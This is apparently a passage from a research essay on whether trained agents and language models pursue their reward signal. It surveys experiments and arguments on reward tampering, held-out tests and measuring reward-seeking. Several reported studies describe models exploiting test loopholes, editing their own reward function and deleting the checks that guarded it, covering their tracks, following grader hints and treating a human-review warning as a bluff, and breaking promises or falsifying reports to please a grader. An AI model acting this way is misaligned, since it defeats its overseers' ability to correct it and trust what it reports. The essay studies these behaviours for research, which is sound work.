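In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) increased the number of runs per condition to ten and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. They left out problems that the original model solved in all 16 attempts. On an easy problem, an honest answer already earns the full reward, so a model gains nothing from cheating. They also found that adding easier problems to the training set reduced exploitation. A held-out test made up of problems the model can solve would have the same weakness as a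 test in which the switch gives no more reward than a diamond.

### Removing the exploit from the training data

*Steering RL Training* also includes an experiment in which the rewards nearly coincide while the loophole stays open. A monitor with access to the real tests found every answer that exploited the loophole, and the researchers removed those answers before each update. The remaining answers earned the correctness reward only if they were correct.

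After this training, the models exploited the loophole in 0.9% of answers, compared with about 0% for the models trained with it closed. The rate rose gradually during training even though no successful exploit contributed to an update. Wong, Engels and Nanda point out that the filter still let through answers that replaced the test function and also solved the problem, and these earned the full reward. Models replaced the function more often as training went on, sometimes alongside a wrong solution.

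The reward was therefore accurate for every answer the algorithm learned from, and training still strengthened the tampering move. In a gridworld, then, a researcher should check the log for tampering *actions* as well as wrong readings. An agent that presses a switch just as it delivers a diamond could leave the signal correct and still learn to press the switch.

In this experiment, penalizing the exploits worked better than removing them and brought the rate back to about 0%. But an agent penalized for tampering has already encountered the opportunity in training, so a test on the same loophole is no longer held out.

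### From flattery to editing the reward

An earlier and better-known experiment, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), kept the most serious tampering opportunity out of training but rewarded milder forms of cheating. It used a series of environments for a language model, each with a worse way to cheat than the one before. In the first, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete.

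In the last environment, the model had access to what looked like its own training code, including a function that computed its reward. The researchers never trained the model there. They ran 32,768 trials and counted how often it changed the function:

| Model | Trials | Changed the reward function | Also covered its tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the earlier environments | 32,768 | 45 | 7 |
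| Trained only to be helpful | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

The first model tampered in about 0.14% of trials. The 95% upper bound on the second model's rate is about 0.003%, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference.

However, this model's training had repeatedly rewarded it for cheating, so the signal and the outcome had diverged many times before the test. The experiment shows that a model rewarded for some kinds of cheating may try another kind that its training never rewarded. It doesn't show how often tampering follows from training in which the signal and the outcome matched. The helpful-only model is closer to that case, and it never tampered.

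Two follow-up experiments tested whether training could remove the tampering. Adding training meant to make the model harmless did not significantly change how often it tampered. Training the model to stop flattering users reduced tampering substantially, but not to the level of the helpful-only model.

Anthropic cautioned that the researchers had told the model it was in training and had given it a hidden scratchpad to reason in. They made no claim about how often the models then in public use would tamper in realistic situations.

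In a public discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the last environment was too confusing to support the paper's description of the results. The prompt told the model that its reward came from a preference model, a separate network trained to rate answers, but the reward file contained no preference model and returned −10 for every answer. The prompt also asked how many training episodes had taken place, but the files didn't include the number. According to this reader, in some of the counted cases the model edited the file for an innocent reason and told the user what it had done.

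A second reader published seven of the transcripts with ratings: two fully malign, one partly malign, three partly benign, and one neither. In one fully malign case, the model deleted the file that checked for changes because it was "blocking me from hacking the reward." In one partly benign case, the model changed the reward to 999, apparently believing this would reveal the number of episodes, and then reported that 999 episodes had taken place.

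A member of the research team replied that the criticism of the environment was fair and that the team hoped to build more realistic ones. He did not accept that the edits were harmless, because the user had asked only for a count and the model had changed the reward function, and sometimes the tests that protected it, without being asked. He agreed that the paper should have said more about the benign-looking cases and said a colleague was adding this to the next draft.

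The 45 cases are therefore edits to a file. Fewer than 45 were deliberate attempts to raise the reward, and the exact number is uncertain. The comparison with the helpful-only model still shows that the earlier training changed the model's behavior, but it doesn't show how much of the change was a new interest in reward and how much was a general readiness to edit files without permission.

Later work used more ordinary coding tasks. Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that models that learn to exploit their rewards can become misaligned more broadly. The difference between GPT-OSS and Qwen in the EleutherAI experiment suggests that the spread from one exploit to another depends on the model. In most cases, fine-tuning made a model more reliable at exploits it could already find on request, and it rarely gave the model a new ability.

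### Holding the exploit back from the reward

A researcher can also hold back a tampering opportunity while choosing the *reward*, and then train new agents with the opportunity open. Metoyer (2026) did this in the preprint *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, using the kind of resettable needs he had studied before. He had a program search for a reward instead of writing one by hand.

Each candidate reward gave the agent four needs: to see new views, to pick things up, to drop them, and to open or close doors and boxes. Twelve numbers set how much each need counted, how much one event relieved it, and how fast it grew back. The program tried 240 candidates, and Metoyer kept the best-performing finalist from the main search method. The search took 1,560 training runs, none of which included an action that reset the needs.

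On a task not used in the search, agents with the selected reward did better than agents trained on the task reward alone and agents with a simple bonus for new views.

Metoyer then added the reset action. Before he trained any agents with it, he predicted that learning would collapse, because the selected reward made a reset worth something from the first step. All four needs start at 0.5, so resetting them immediately pays

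$$P_0=\sum_k w_k\,(0.5)^2\approx0.64,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of need $k$. Because all four weights are positive, this is also the most that an agent can earn from its needs in one episode.

He trained 20 new agents with the reset and 20 without it, all from scratch. The learning score is the average success rate over the whole of training:

| | Without reset | With reset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean learning score | 0.829 | 0.136 |
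| Agents that learned to solve the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Need reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
| Steps spent on the reset action, last tenth of training | 0.004% | 7.9% |

With the reset, agents collected about 0.045 more need reward per episode and mostly failed to learn the task. They scored below the 0.286 of agents that had only the task reward, although Metoyer used different random seeds for those agents and had not planned a formal test of this comparison.

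The search could not have selected for resistance to the reset, because no candidate encountered a reset during the search. As Metoyer puts it, "A selection environment can only select against failures it contains." The result covers one reward in one task, with a reset that carried no penalty, and a different search might have found a more robust reward by luck.

Every agent in the right-hand column had the working reset from its first training step, so the result does not show what an agent trained without the reset would do if it later became available. Metoyer compared $T(W_0)$ in $W_0$ with $T(W_1)$ in $W_1$, but never ran $T(W_0)$ in $W_1$.

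His data allow a prediction for the missing test. The agents in the left-hand column had the same button, but it did nothing, and by the end of training they pressed it on only 0.004% of steps. If someone froze one of these policies and then made the button work, the agent would see exactly what it had seen before until its first press, so the probability of that press would not change. The agent would press the button in about 0.08% of 20-step episodes, or one in 1,250.

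Training with the button working ruins learning, but the frozen agents would then almost never touch it, even though the reward and the button are the same. The low rate would mainly reflect that the agents had learned to avoid a useless action and had no sign that it had become useful. A fair held-out test would have to include such a sign, for example a light that the agents had learned to associate with working buttons.

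### Why gridworld evidence is scarce

Published frozen-policy tests of tampering in gridworld agents are very hard to find. The closest experiments each leave out part of the procedure.

Leike and colleagues trained their agents with the bucket already in the tomato world. Langlois and Everitt's training environment likewise included the button that disables the off switch. Kumar and colleagues trained agents in REALab with the movable blocks in the room. Uesato and colleagues tested trained policies there, but those policies had already had many chances to learn what moving a block does.

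Çağatan and Zhao tested some language models on the text version of the tomato world without further training, so the models' parameters were fixed. These models had never learned to water tomatoes in a world without the bucket, so the test had no clean training run to compare with. The prompt also didn't mention a reward.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle for small agents. The final stage of *Found by Search* included 340 training runs and cost Metoyer about $5. At that price, training 100 agents would cost about $1.50, and testing frozen copies of them with a working switch, a decoy and a switch that lowers the signal would add very little. By comparison, each run in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours on four high-end graphics processors.

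The main difficulty is teaching a small agent about the switch without rewarding the agent for pressing it. Many gridworld agents learn only which actions have led to reward, so an agent that has never pressed the switch has no basis for choosing it. Language models can read about an opportunity to tamper before they use it, which may be one reason the closest existing tests use them.

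## What does it show if the agent tampers in the held-out test, or does not?

When the wall in the diamond world opens, a frozen agent may go to the switch or keep delivering diamonds. Researchers disagree about which to expect because they disagree about what reward does to a network during training.

### Why an agent might never start to tamper

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, and that an agent need not want reward just because reward shaped it. In his example, a person presses a reward button each time an agent puts trash in a can. The network is processing trash and cans at the time, so each press strengthens those computations. If the agent later works out what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because no update has strengthened a plan to do that.

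An agent trained behind the wall is in the same position. Training strengthened the computations that recognize a diamond and steer toward the goal area, and the agent has never pressed the switch. By Turner's reasoning, it should keep delivering diamonds even if it knows exactly what the switch would do to the sensor.

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanied reward just as strongly as it selects for reward itself. The argument is a reply to the common objection that trained agents should pursue reward because training selects for high reward. If an agent got reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal was the only red object in the world, training favored reaching red objects exactly as much as getting reward. In the diamond world, deliveries, sensor readings of 1 and arrivals at the goal area with a diamond all occurred together, so selection favored none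 of them over the others. Turner's argument therefore weakens the case for expecting tampering, but it doesn't show that the agent cares about diamonds.

Turner limits his prediction to algorithms that make rewarded actions more likely without planning through a model of the world. He agrees that an agent that happens to press the button early in training will press it more often afterward, so he would keep the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it. In a 2025 note, he adds that he had overlooked that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

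Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay, accepts its central point that reinforcement learning doesn't by definition make an agent pursue reward. But he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, and cites a language model that cheated on the tests for its code. His view is compatible with the essay, because reinforcement learning may still often produce agents that seek reward.

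### Refusing to try the switch

In the cases so far, an agent that never pressed the switch had either not found it or gained nothing from it. Turner adds that a capable agent could also refuse to try it. Suppose the agent cares about diamonds and is still learning when the wall opens. It foresees that pressing the switch would bring a high reward, so the next update would make it more likely to press again, and it would end up delivering fewer diamonds. It therefore avoids the switch, as a person may refuse an addictive drug because of what they would want afterward.

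This changes what we can infer from a training log with no presses. The earlier calculations treated exploration as random moves, but an agent that can foresee its own updates partly chooses what it explores. Its goal might then survive training because the agent avoided the experience that would have changed it.

The same foresight could also lead an agent to tamper. In a puzzle from the debate over Turner's essay, an agent likes raspberries and expects a high reward for picking blueberries. If each update strengthens the motive behind the latest action, picking blueberries would give it a taste for blueberries, so it should avoid them. But if the training process compares whole policies by their total reward and keeps the best, the agent can preserve its liking for raspberries by picking blueberries, because a high score keeps its present policy in use. By the same logic, an agent that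 cares about diamonds might press the switch to keep caring about them.

No update follows a held-out test, so pressing the switch can't change or protect the agent's goal. However, an agent that understands training may not know that its policy is frozen. Small gridworld agents don't understand training, so they can't foresee either effect on their goals.

A more serious reply is that limited exploration can teach an agent to value the task over the reward only if the two almost always agree during training. When people rate an AI system's answers, the system can nearly always score a little higher by considering what the rater will like, so training tends to reinforce thoughts about the rater. This small advantage pushes the system toward pursuing the reward signal, though other parts of the training procedure may favor a policy that scores slightly lower.

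Behind a solid wall, the reward signal matches the outcome perfectly because the designer built the world that way, which gives Turner's prediction the best possible conditions. If the frozen agent ignored the switch, we would learn little about an agent whose training reward was always slightly wrong.

### Tampering without wanting reward

One can also accept that trained policies don't pursue reward and still expect them to tamper. When the agent's computer is part of the world, "reward" could mean the sensor reading, the output of the reward function, or a number in the computer's memory. A policy that cared about reward would have to care about one of these in particular, and each is a fact about the world, just as the delivery of a diamond is.

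Training can favor tampering without determining which of these things the policy cares about. It searches for policies that collect a lot of reward, so where tampering yields the most reward, a powerful enough search should tend to find a policy that tampers. By this argument, whether the agent tampers depends on how powerful the search is, how easily a policy can tamper, and the learner's inductive bias.

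The usual objection is that real algorithms don't compare all possible policies. They adjust the current one, using only what it did. If the network went left at a fork, the update contains no information about what would have happened on the right. Defenders of the argument answer that a more sophisticated algorithm could choose its own experiments to find out where reward comes from.

When an agent trains behind a solid wall, policies that would tamper in the open room score no higher than policies that would not. The power of the search therefore makes no difference, and only the inductive bias can favor one kind of policy over the other. The argument is a reason to expect tampering from agents that train with the wall open, but no clear prediction for the held-out test follows from it, so a frozen agent that ignored the switch would not be evidence against it.

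### Seeing past rewards in a new way

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) disagree with Turner much more directly in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an advanced agent that never had a chance to tamper in training may later reinterpret its past rewards, and may tamper as soon as it gets access to the reward mechanism.

They compare the agent to a bear cub that does tricks because its trainer rewards it with fish. Once the cub has grown into a grizzly and understands its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands and no longer has a reason to do the tricks.

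A similar argument applies to an AI agent that has done many kinds of tasks and received a reward for each. A simple agent only associates rewards with finished tasks, but a smarter one that knows how its training works notices that a high number arrived in the same memory location every time. If it can write to that location, it can give itself the highest reward at every step without doing any task. Bengio and colleagues call this the "uniquely *correct*" way to generalize.

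The argument assumes that after training, the agent still chooses its actions for the reward it expects, even if no reward ever comes. Given that assumption, it is reasonable to conclude that an informed agent would tamper, but Turner rejects the assumption. An agent whose training strengthened computations about trash could learn all about the memory location and still have no reason to tamper with it.

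Turner reports that he challenged Bengio about this after a talk and that Bengio was incredulous that anyone disagreed. A commenter suggested that they had misunderstood each other, since Bengio may have meant that *training* searches for a high-reward policy, while Turner meant that the resulting *policy* need not aim at reward. Turner replied that Bengio's claims had been about trained policies in situations unlike their training, although Bengio later seemed to soften them. If Turner understood him correctly, they disagree about how trained policies behave in the kind of situation that a held-out test creates.

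A researcher could test two copies of the same frozen agent and explain the switch to only one of them. If Turner is right, the explanation will make no difference to an agent trained behind the wall, but if Bengio and colleagues are right, it could be enough to make the agent tamper, provided the agent understands its own training. Bengio and colleagues expect that understanding to require a lot of knowledge about computing and machine learning, which no gridworld agent has.

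Bengio and colleagues also expect a capable agent to hide its intentions until it can tamper without anyone stopping it. If they are right, an agent that leaves the switch alone may be waiting for such a chance, so leaving it alone would count against their view only if the agent had no reason to wait.

Their argument also depends on the variety of tasks. Across many different tasks, the memory location may be the only thing that all the rewards have in common. In the diamond world, "I delivered a diamond" explains every reward just as well. The mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, supports the view that variety matters. It divides attempts at a task into those where the agent reasons about how the grader will score it and those where the agent relies on a skill specific to the task. Training favors reasoning about the grader if it scores higher from the start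 or improves quickly enough to catch up. When improvements carry over between tasks, adding more kinds of task can make this reasoning dominant even if it was rare at first.

The essay reports no experiment with trained agents and warns against taking its details seriously. For instance, its model assumes that getting better at a task-specific skill never helps attempts that reason about the grader. The model also counts an agent as reward-seeking even if reasoning about the grader leads it to do what the designer intended, so it doesn't predict tampering. Still, the model gives a reason to expect less reward-seeking from an agent trained on one task in one room than from an agent with broad training. The broadly trained agent might therefore tamper with the switch even if the narrowly trained one leaves it alone.

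### Can a frozen network follow a change in reward?

A thought experiment with two levers shows how a network with memory can respond to a change in reward even after its parameters are frozen.

Each pull of a lever gives a reward of 1 or 0. Two networks learn to pull the left lever because it gives a 1 more often. A researcher then freezes both networks' parameters and swaps the levers. The first network has no inputs, so its choices can't change and it keeps pulling the left lever. The second is a recurrent network that receives the result of its previous pull at each step. If the levers sometimes swapped during training, it may have learned to switch levers after a run of 0s, which it can still do with frozen parameters.

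We can work out how many failures it should take. Suppose the better lever pays 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and the chance that the levers have just swapped is 1 in 1,000. A failure on the left lever is then four times as likely if they have swapped. After $k$ failures in a row, the odds of a swap are

$$\frac{1}{999}\times 4^k,$$

ignoring the possibility that the swap happened partway through the run. After four failures, the probability of a swap is about 20%. After five, it is just over 50%, and the right lever becomes the better choice. A network that had learned this well would pull the left lever five more times and then abruptly change sides.

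Something close to this works in practice. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks on pairs of levers whose payout rates changed at random between episodes. Each episode had 100 pulls, and the network received its last action, its last reward and the number of the pull as inputs. After 20,000 training episodes, they froze the networks' weights and tested them on 300 new episodes. The best networks lost less reward to bad pulls than two standard algorithms for this problem, though more than the optimal method. When the reward was removed from the inputs, performance fell to chance. The payout rates stayed fixed within each episode in this experiment, but changed during the episode in another experiment in the paper.

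However, receiving the reward as an input is not enough for a network to learn about swaps. If one lever had always been better during training, the recurrent network would not have learned about them, and both networks would pull that lever. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) found this behavior in recurrent networks that received their previous reward. One lever always gave a reward of 0. The other gave −1 on average over all episodes, but its average varied between episodes. When this variation was small, the networks learned to choose the safe lever every time, even in episodes where the risky lever was better.

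A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose one pull of the risky lever is enough to reveal its average payoff $\mu$ for the episode. In an episode of $T$ pulls, the expected gain from checking is

$$-1+(T-1)\,E[\max(\mu,0)].$$

The first pull lowers reward by 1 on average, and after that the agent uses the risky lever only if $\mu$ is positive. If $\mu$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 between episodes, the risky lever is better about 2.3% of the time. In an episode of 100 pulls, the expected later gain is then only about 0.42, so checking isn't worthwhile. With a standard deviation of 1, the expected later gain is about 8.2, which easily makes checking worthwhile. Checking would also be worthwhile with the smaller standard deviation if episodes had 1,000 pulls, because the expected later gain would be about 4.2.

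Near the boundary between these two strategies, training can produce either one. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks there that differed only in their random starting conditions. Some never tried the risky lever, while others explored and learned. Far from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved similarly. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to explore first. Two agents could therefore react differently when the wall opens, even if both are typical results of the same training procedure.

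An agent behind the wall has had no practice adapting to changes in the source of reward, because only delivering diamonds ever moved the sensor. Even if it had learned to look for alternatives after failures, opening the wall wouldn't prompt it to do so, since deliveries still earn as much as before. The lever experiments show only that a frozen policy can use the signal to decide what to do next. They can't show whether an agent would choose the signal over the outcome, because a lever has no outcome apart from its payoff.

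### What each result could mean

Suppose the researcher tests an agent with a working switch and a decoy that looks the same and is equally far away. The table lists three possible results for four kinds of agent. The signal-directed agent appears twice because its behavior depends on whether it knows that only one switch raises the sensor reading. The percentages are made up, and each row adds to 100%.

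| Agent | Presses only the working switch | Presses neither | Presses both about equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-directed | Unlikely (2%) | Expected (93%) | Possible (5%) |
| Signal-directed and informed | Expected (85%) | Possible (10%) | Unlikely (5%) |
| Signal-directed and uninformed | Only by luck (5%) | Likely (75%) | Possible (20%) |
| Routine | Only by accident (3%) | Likely (77%) | Possible (20%) |

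*The outcome-directed agent* normally ignores both switches, because pressing the working one would leave it with fewer diamonds and the decoy does nothing. It might try both equally if it has learned that switches open doors and is looking for a shorter delivery route. It would press only the working switch if it misunderstood the sensor, for example by taking a high reading as proof that a diamond had arrived. A very capable agent of this kind might also press it to protect its goal from further training, as in the raspberry example.

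*The informed signal-directed agent* goes to the working switch because it stands to gain 4 units of signal. It may press neither switch if it can't find its way to the working one or expects someone to punish tampering. It would press both only if it knew what the two switches did but couldn't tell them apart.

*The uninformed signal-directed agent* has no reason to give up a delivery route that it knows will raise the signal. If it tends to investigate unfamiliar objects, it will try the decoy as readily as the working switch, so a single press of the working switch could be luck.

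*The agent with a routine* follows its usual path past both switches. If it practiced on a door switch during training, its routine may include pressing any switch it comes near, in which case it will press both. It would press only the working one if its usual moves happened to lead only there because of some detail of the room.

With these numbers, we can work out how much each result shows. If all four kinds of agent are equally likely at first, pressing only the working switch raises the probability of the informed signal-directed agent from 25% to

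$$\frac{0.85}{0.02+0.85+0.05+0.03}\approx 89\%.$$

If the agent presses neither switch, the probability that it is outcome-directed rises only from 25% to 36%, because the uninformed agent and the routine would probably press neither too. If the agent presses both equally, it is most likely the uninformed agent or the routine, at 40% each.

Without the decoy, the evidence would be much weaker. If everything in the last column became a press of the working switch, an agent that pressed it would have only a 62% probability of being signal-directed and informed.

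### What would make each result strong evidence

A preference for the working switch is stronger evidence if the agent also avoids the switch that jams the sensor at 0, and if it shows the preference from its first choices. The kind of undecided agent that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe would press once to find out where its reward comes from, so a single press is weaker evidence than a plan that uses the rest of the episode.

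Offering several dissimilar ways to tamper would also help. One room might contain a switch, another a movable sensor and a third a cover for the camera. A learned attraction to switches would explain tampering only in the first room. If an agent found the way to a higher signal in each room, and gave up diamonds for it every time, its behavior would be very hard to explain unless it was pursuing the signal.

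Tampering shows that an agent is pursuing its reward only if it also gets the agent more reward than solving the task would. Some of Metoyer's agents pressed reset more often than random choice would, although solving the task would have gotten them more reward, so presses like theirs don't show this.

If the agent presses neither switch, the researcher first has to rule out ignorance. In the example, ruling out the uninformed agent raises the probability of the outcome-directed agent from 36% to 52%. The main remaining alternative is that the agent follows a fixed routine. The researcher can test this by moving the diamond or blocking the usual path, since an agent that still delivers diamonds isn't following one. Ruling out the routine as well raises the probability to 90%.

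This last figure depends heavily on the assumption that an informed signal-directed agent would refrain from tampering only 10% of the time. If the agent might suspect a test and wait for a better chance, as Bengio and colleagues expect of capable agents, 40% might be more realistic, and the probability would be 70%. For a small gridworld agent that knows nothing about researchers or tests, the researcher only needs to allow for the chance that it lacks the skill to tamper or would gain too little from tampering.

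Passing all these checks wouldn't show that the agent cares about diamonds in particular. By Turner's argument, training favored everything that correlated with reward, so the agent might want to bring any shiny object to the goal area. Leaving the switch alone is evidence against the agent wanting to raise the sensor reading, but it doesn't distinguish between goals that the switch doesn't help achieve.

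These requirements also apply to tests of language models. Turner has since cited the fact that the model in Anthropic's experiment so rarely changed its reward function as evidence for his view. But critics found the environment confusing, so the model may often have failed to understand how its reward worked. Turner predicted a low rate of tampering, but we would also expect one from a model that wants reward and doesn't see how to get it.

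### Goals that form or change during the test

All of this assumes that the agent already had a definite goal when the wall opened, but it may not have. Suppose the researcher explains the switch to one of two frozen copies, and only that copy goes on to tamper. We would expect this result if the agent had been pursuing the signal all along and didn't know what the switch did. We would also expect it if the agent had no such goal until the explanation changed how it saw its past rewards.

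The difference matters to someone who wants to know what training produced, but not much to someone who only wants to know whether the agent will tamper once it is informed. The researcher could try telling the agent separately that the switch raises the sensor reading and that its rewards came from the sensor. An agent that already wants a high reading needs only the first fact, while an agent that reinterprets its rewards also needs the second. If the agent starts to press the switch only after learning the second fact, it probably wasn't pursuing the sensor reading. But it could have been pursuing reward all along without knowing where reward came from, so even this test would not show that a new goal had formed.

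Training may also have given the agent both goals. While the wall stood, wanting diamonds and wanting a high reading led to the same actions, so the agent never had to choose between them. Its first choice in the open room might then depend on how much signal the switch gives. For example, it might keep delivering diamonds if the switch gives 6 units but go to the switch if it gives 60. A researcher who tested only one amount would wrongly classify the agent as solely outcome-directed or solely signal-directed. Testing separate frozen copies with different amounts would show where the choice changes, provided each copy knew how much signal its switch gave.

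## What evidence other than tampering can separate the two goals?

A held-out tampering test works only if the agent understands the switch and gains by using it. Researchers can also try to separate the two goals without giving the agent a way to tamper. They change what the agent believes about the signal while leaving the outcome alone, or what it believes about the outcome while leaving the signal alone, and see which change affects its behavior.

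Suppose the diamond world has a second goal area. Fetching a diamond and delivering it takes 5 steps for the near area, as before, and 10 steps for the far area. In a 10-step episode, the agent can make two near deliveries or one far delivery. Both areas work during training, so every agent learns to use the near one. The researcher makes two copies of the trained agent. One copy comes to believe that the near sensor is dead, and the other comes to believe that the near area crushes each diamond just after the sensor counts it.

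| What the copy believes | Near area: signal, outcome | Far area: signal, outcome | Outcome-directed agent | Signal-directed agent | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The near sensor is dead | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | Near | Far | Near |
| The near area crushes diamonds | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | Far | Near | Near |

No choice in this table involves tampering. Even when the signal-directed agent walks to the far area, it delivers a real diamond to a working sensor. Testing both beliefs also identifies the routine, which looks outcome-directed in the first row and signal-directed in the second. But the comparison works only if the agent has beliefs of this kind and the researcher can change them.

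### A maze where the floor predicts the reward

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) make the general case for such manipulations. They studied trained gridworld agents as black boxes, working through six questions an analyst might ask, and argue that observation alone can't answer any of them.

An agent that reaches a reward may be guided by the reward or by something else. Two agents trained in T-shaped mazes with a reward pill at the end of one arm. Agent A trained only on mazes with a sand floor and the pill on the left, or a grass floor and the pill on the right. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill location. In the two kinds of maze familiar to both, each agent went to the pill about 99% of the time, so an analyst who only watched them in those mazes could not have told them apart.

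Déletang and colleagues then moved the pill at random without changing the floor. With the pill placed on the left in this way, agent B went left with probability 0.996 and agent A with probability 0.536. They calculated these figures with the formula

$$P(T=\text{left}\mid do(R=\text{left}))=\sum_f P(T=\text{left}\mid F=f,\,R=\text{left})\,P(F=f),$$

where $T$ is the end the agent chooses, $R$ is the pill's location and $F$ is the floor. The *do* means that the analyst set the pill's location instead of merely observing it. An agent that goes only by the floor turns left on sand and right on grass, wherever the pill is. If each floor comes up half the time, the sum is $1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12=0.5$, close to agent A's result. In the familiar mazes, a pill on the left always came with sand, so the grass term never showed up.

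When the analysts changed the floor instead, the floor almost completely determined agent A's choice, while agent B went to each end about equally often. The analysts already suspected the floor in this case, but Déletang and colleagues warn that finding out what does guide an agent can be much harder than finding out that the reward doesn't.

The result identifies the feature that controls agent A's choice, but it gives no reason to think that agent A wants to be on sand or grass, because a rule such as "turn left on sand" would be enough to produce the same choice.

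### A stray field in the prompt

A researcher can write a claim about the reward into a language model's prompt. OpenAI had found that its reasoning model o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their tasks were graded or supervised as reinforcement learning went on. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a small test built to study this. A user asks for one kind of number, and a stray field in the prompt contains a hint that another kind earns the reward. The "gaming rate" is how often the model follows the hint, which in the post means giving an odd number.

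The researchers compared three versions of o3: an early and a late checkpoint (saved copies of the model) from the part of its reinforcement learning that trained its capabilities, and the released model, which had also been through safety training. The wording of the instructions had a large effect, but the late checkpoint consistently gamed more than the other two.

One explanation is that the model follows any hint that stands out. To test this, the researchers renamed the field. Over training, the model increasingly followed hints labeled "score" or "grade", but it didn't follow hints when the label suggested something to keep low, such as "cost" or "loss". A label like "loss" serves the same purpose as a switch that jams the diamond sensor at 0, because the cue is just as noticeable but acting on it should make the score worse.

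The late checkpoint also worked to find out what the hint was. When the researchers wrote it in brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, the model decoded it by reasoning and followed it. It still gamed some of the time when the prompt called gaming misaligned or warned that a human would review its reasoning. In some of these cases it decided the threat of review was a bluff.

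That reaction shows a weakness of the method, because a model may not believe the prompt. The post warns that researchers can't tell a model that odd numbers lead to shutdown and assume it acts as if that were true. A model might also take the hint as a clue to what the user really wants. The gaming rate therefore depends on how the model interprets the prompt as well as on its goal.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

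In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to avoid this problem by changing the model's beliefs through training. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that it represents its grader (the process that scores its answers) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, so earning high reward isn't enough to qualify.

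A model's answer to a prompt can badly mislead researchers about its goal. In one transcript, a model said it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Its answer looked loyal to the users, but it was trying to please a grader.

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a matter of style with no right answer. In Python, for instance, a programmer can build a list in one line, called a comprehension, or item by item in a for-loop. Also choose an authority to set against the grader, such as users or OpenAI's leadership.
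2. Have a language model write thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and the other authority prefers loops. Write a second collection with the two preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each collection. The documents describe what each authority prefers but never how AI models behave, so that the copies can't simply imitate an example.
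4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

Let $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ be the rate of feature $f$ in the copy that believes the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers its opposite. The *grader gap* is

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader's preference and −1 for one that always follows the other authority's. It is 0 for a model that writes comprehensions 80% of the time whatever either of them prefers, because the model's bias toward comprehensions cancels out.

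The documents include an opposing authority because earlier trials without one failed. Højmark and colleagues first tried instilling one authority's preference at a time, in models they had trained to please a known authority. One model, which aimed to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law and wrote comprehensions, just as a model that cared about the law would. Similarly, a model that wants to help its user might copy the grader's preference because it assumes the user shares it. When the documents say that the user wants the opposite, that assumption can no longer explain the copying.

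Much of the paper reports the gap in log-odds, where the odds of a rate $R$ are $R/(1-R)$:

$$\Delta_f=\ln\frac{R(G_f,D_{\neg f})}{1-R(G_f,D_{\neg f})}-\ln\frac{R(G_{\neg f},D_f)}{1-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)}.$$

Comparing odds helps when a feature is rare or nearly universal. A rise from 1% to 5% is only 4 percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by about five.

### How the gap changed over training

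Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training, before any safety training. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

On average, the grader gap rose from the early to the late checkpoints against every other authority: users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law used as a control. Gaps between pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some other tasks, including more realistic programming exercises.

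The flat pairs suggest that the late checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to any authority they read about. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that later checkpoints learned the documents better. As a model learned each party's preferences better, a constant liking for the grader would produce a growing grader gap, while the gap between users and leadership would stay near zero if the model didn't care which of them it pleased. Højmark and colleagues examined this possibility separately, along with the effect of longer reasoning, and found that neither adequately accounted for the rise.

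A later experiment used honesty instead of style. In one programming task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool it needs to finish the task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
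|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise in about 87% of runs before it read any of the documents, so most of the change came from the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty. That copy kept its promise in 91% of runs, and anyone who saw only those runs might have called it honest. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

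### Checking the method on models with known aims

The gap is weak evidence about a model's goal unless it is larger in models that do pursue the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues checked this with two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to tamper by editing the files that tested their code so that it would pass.

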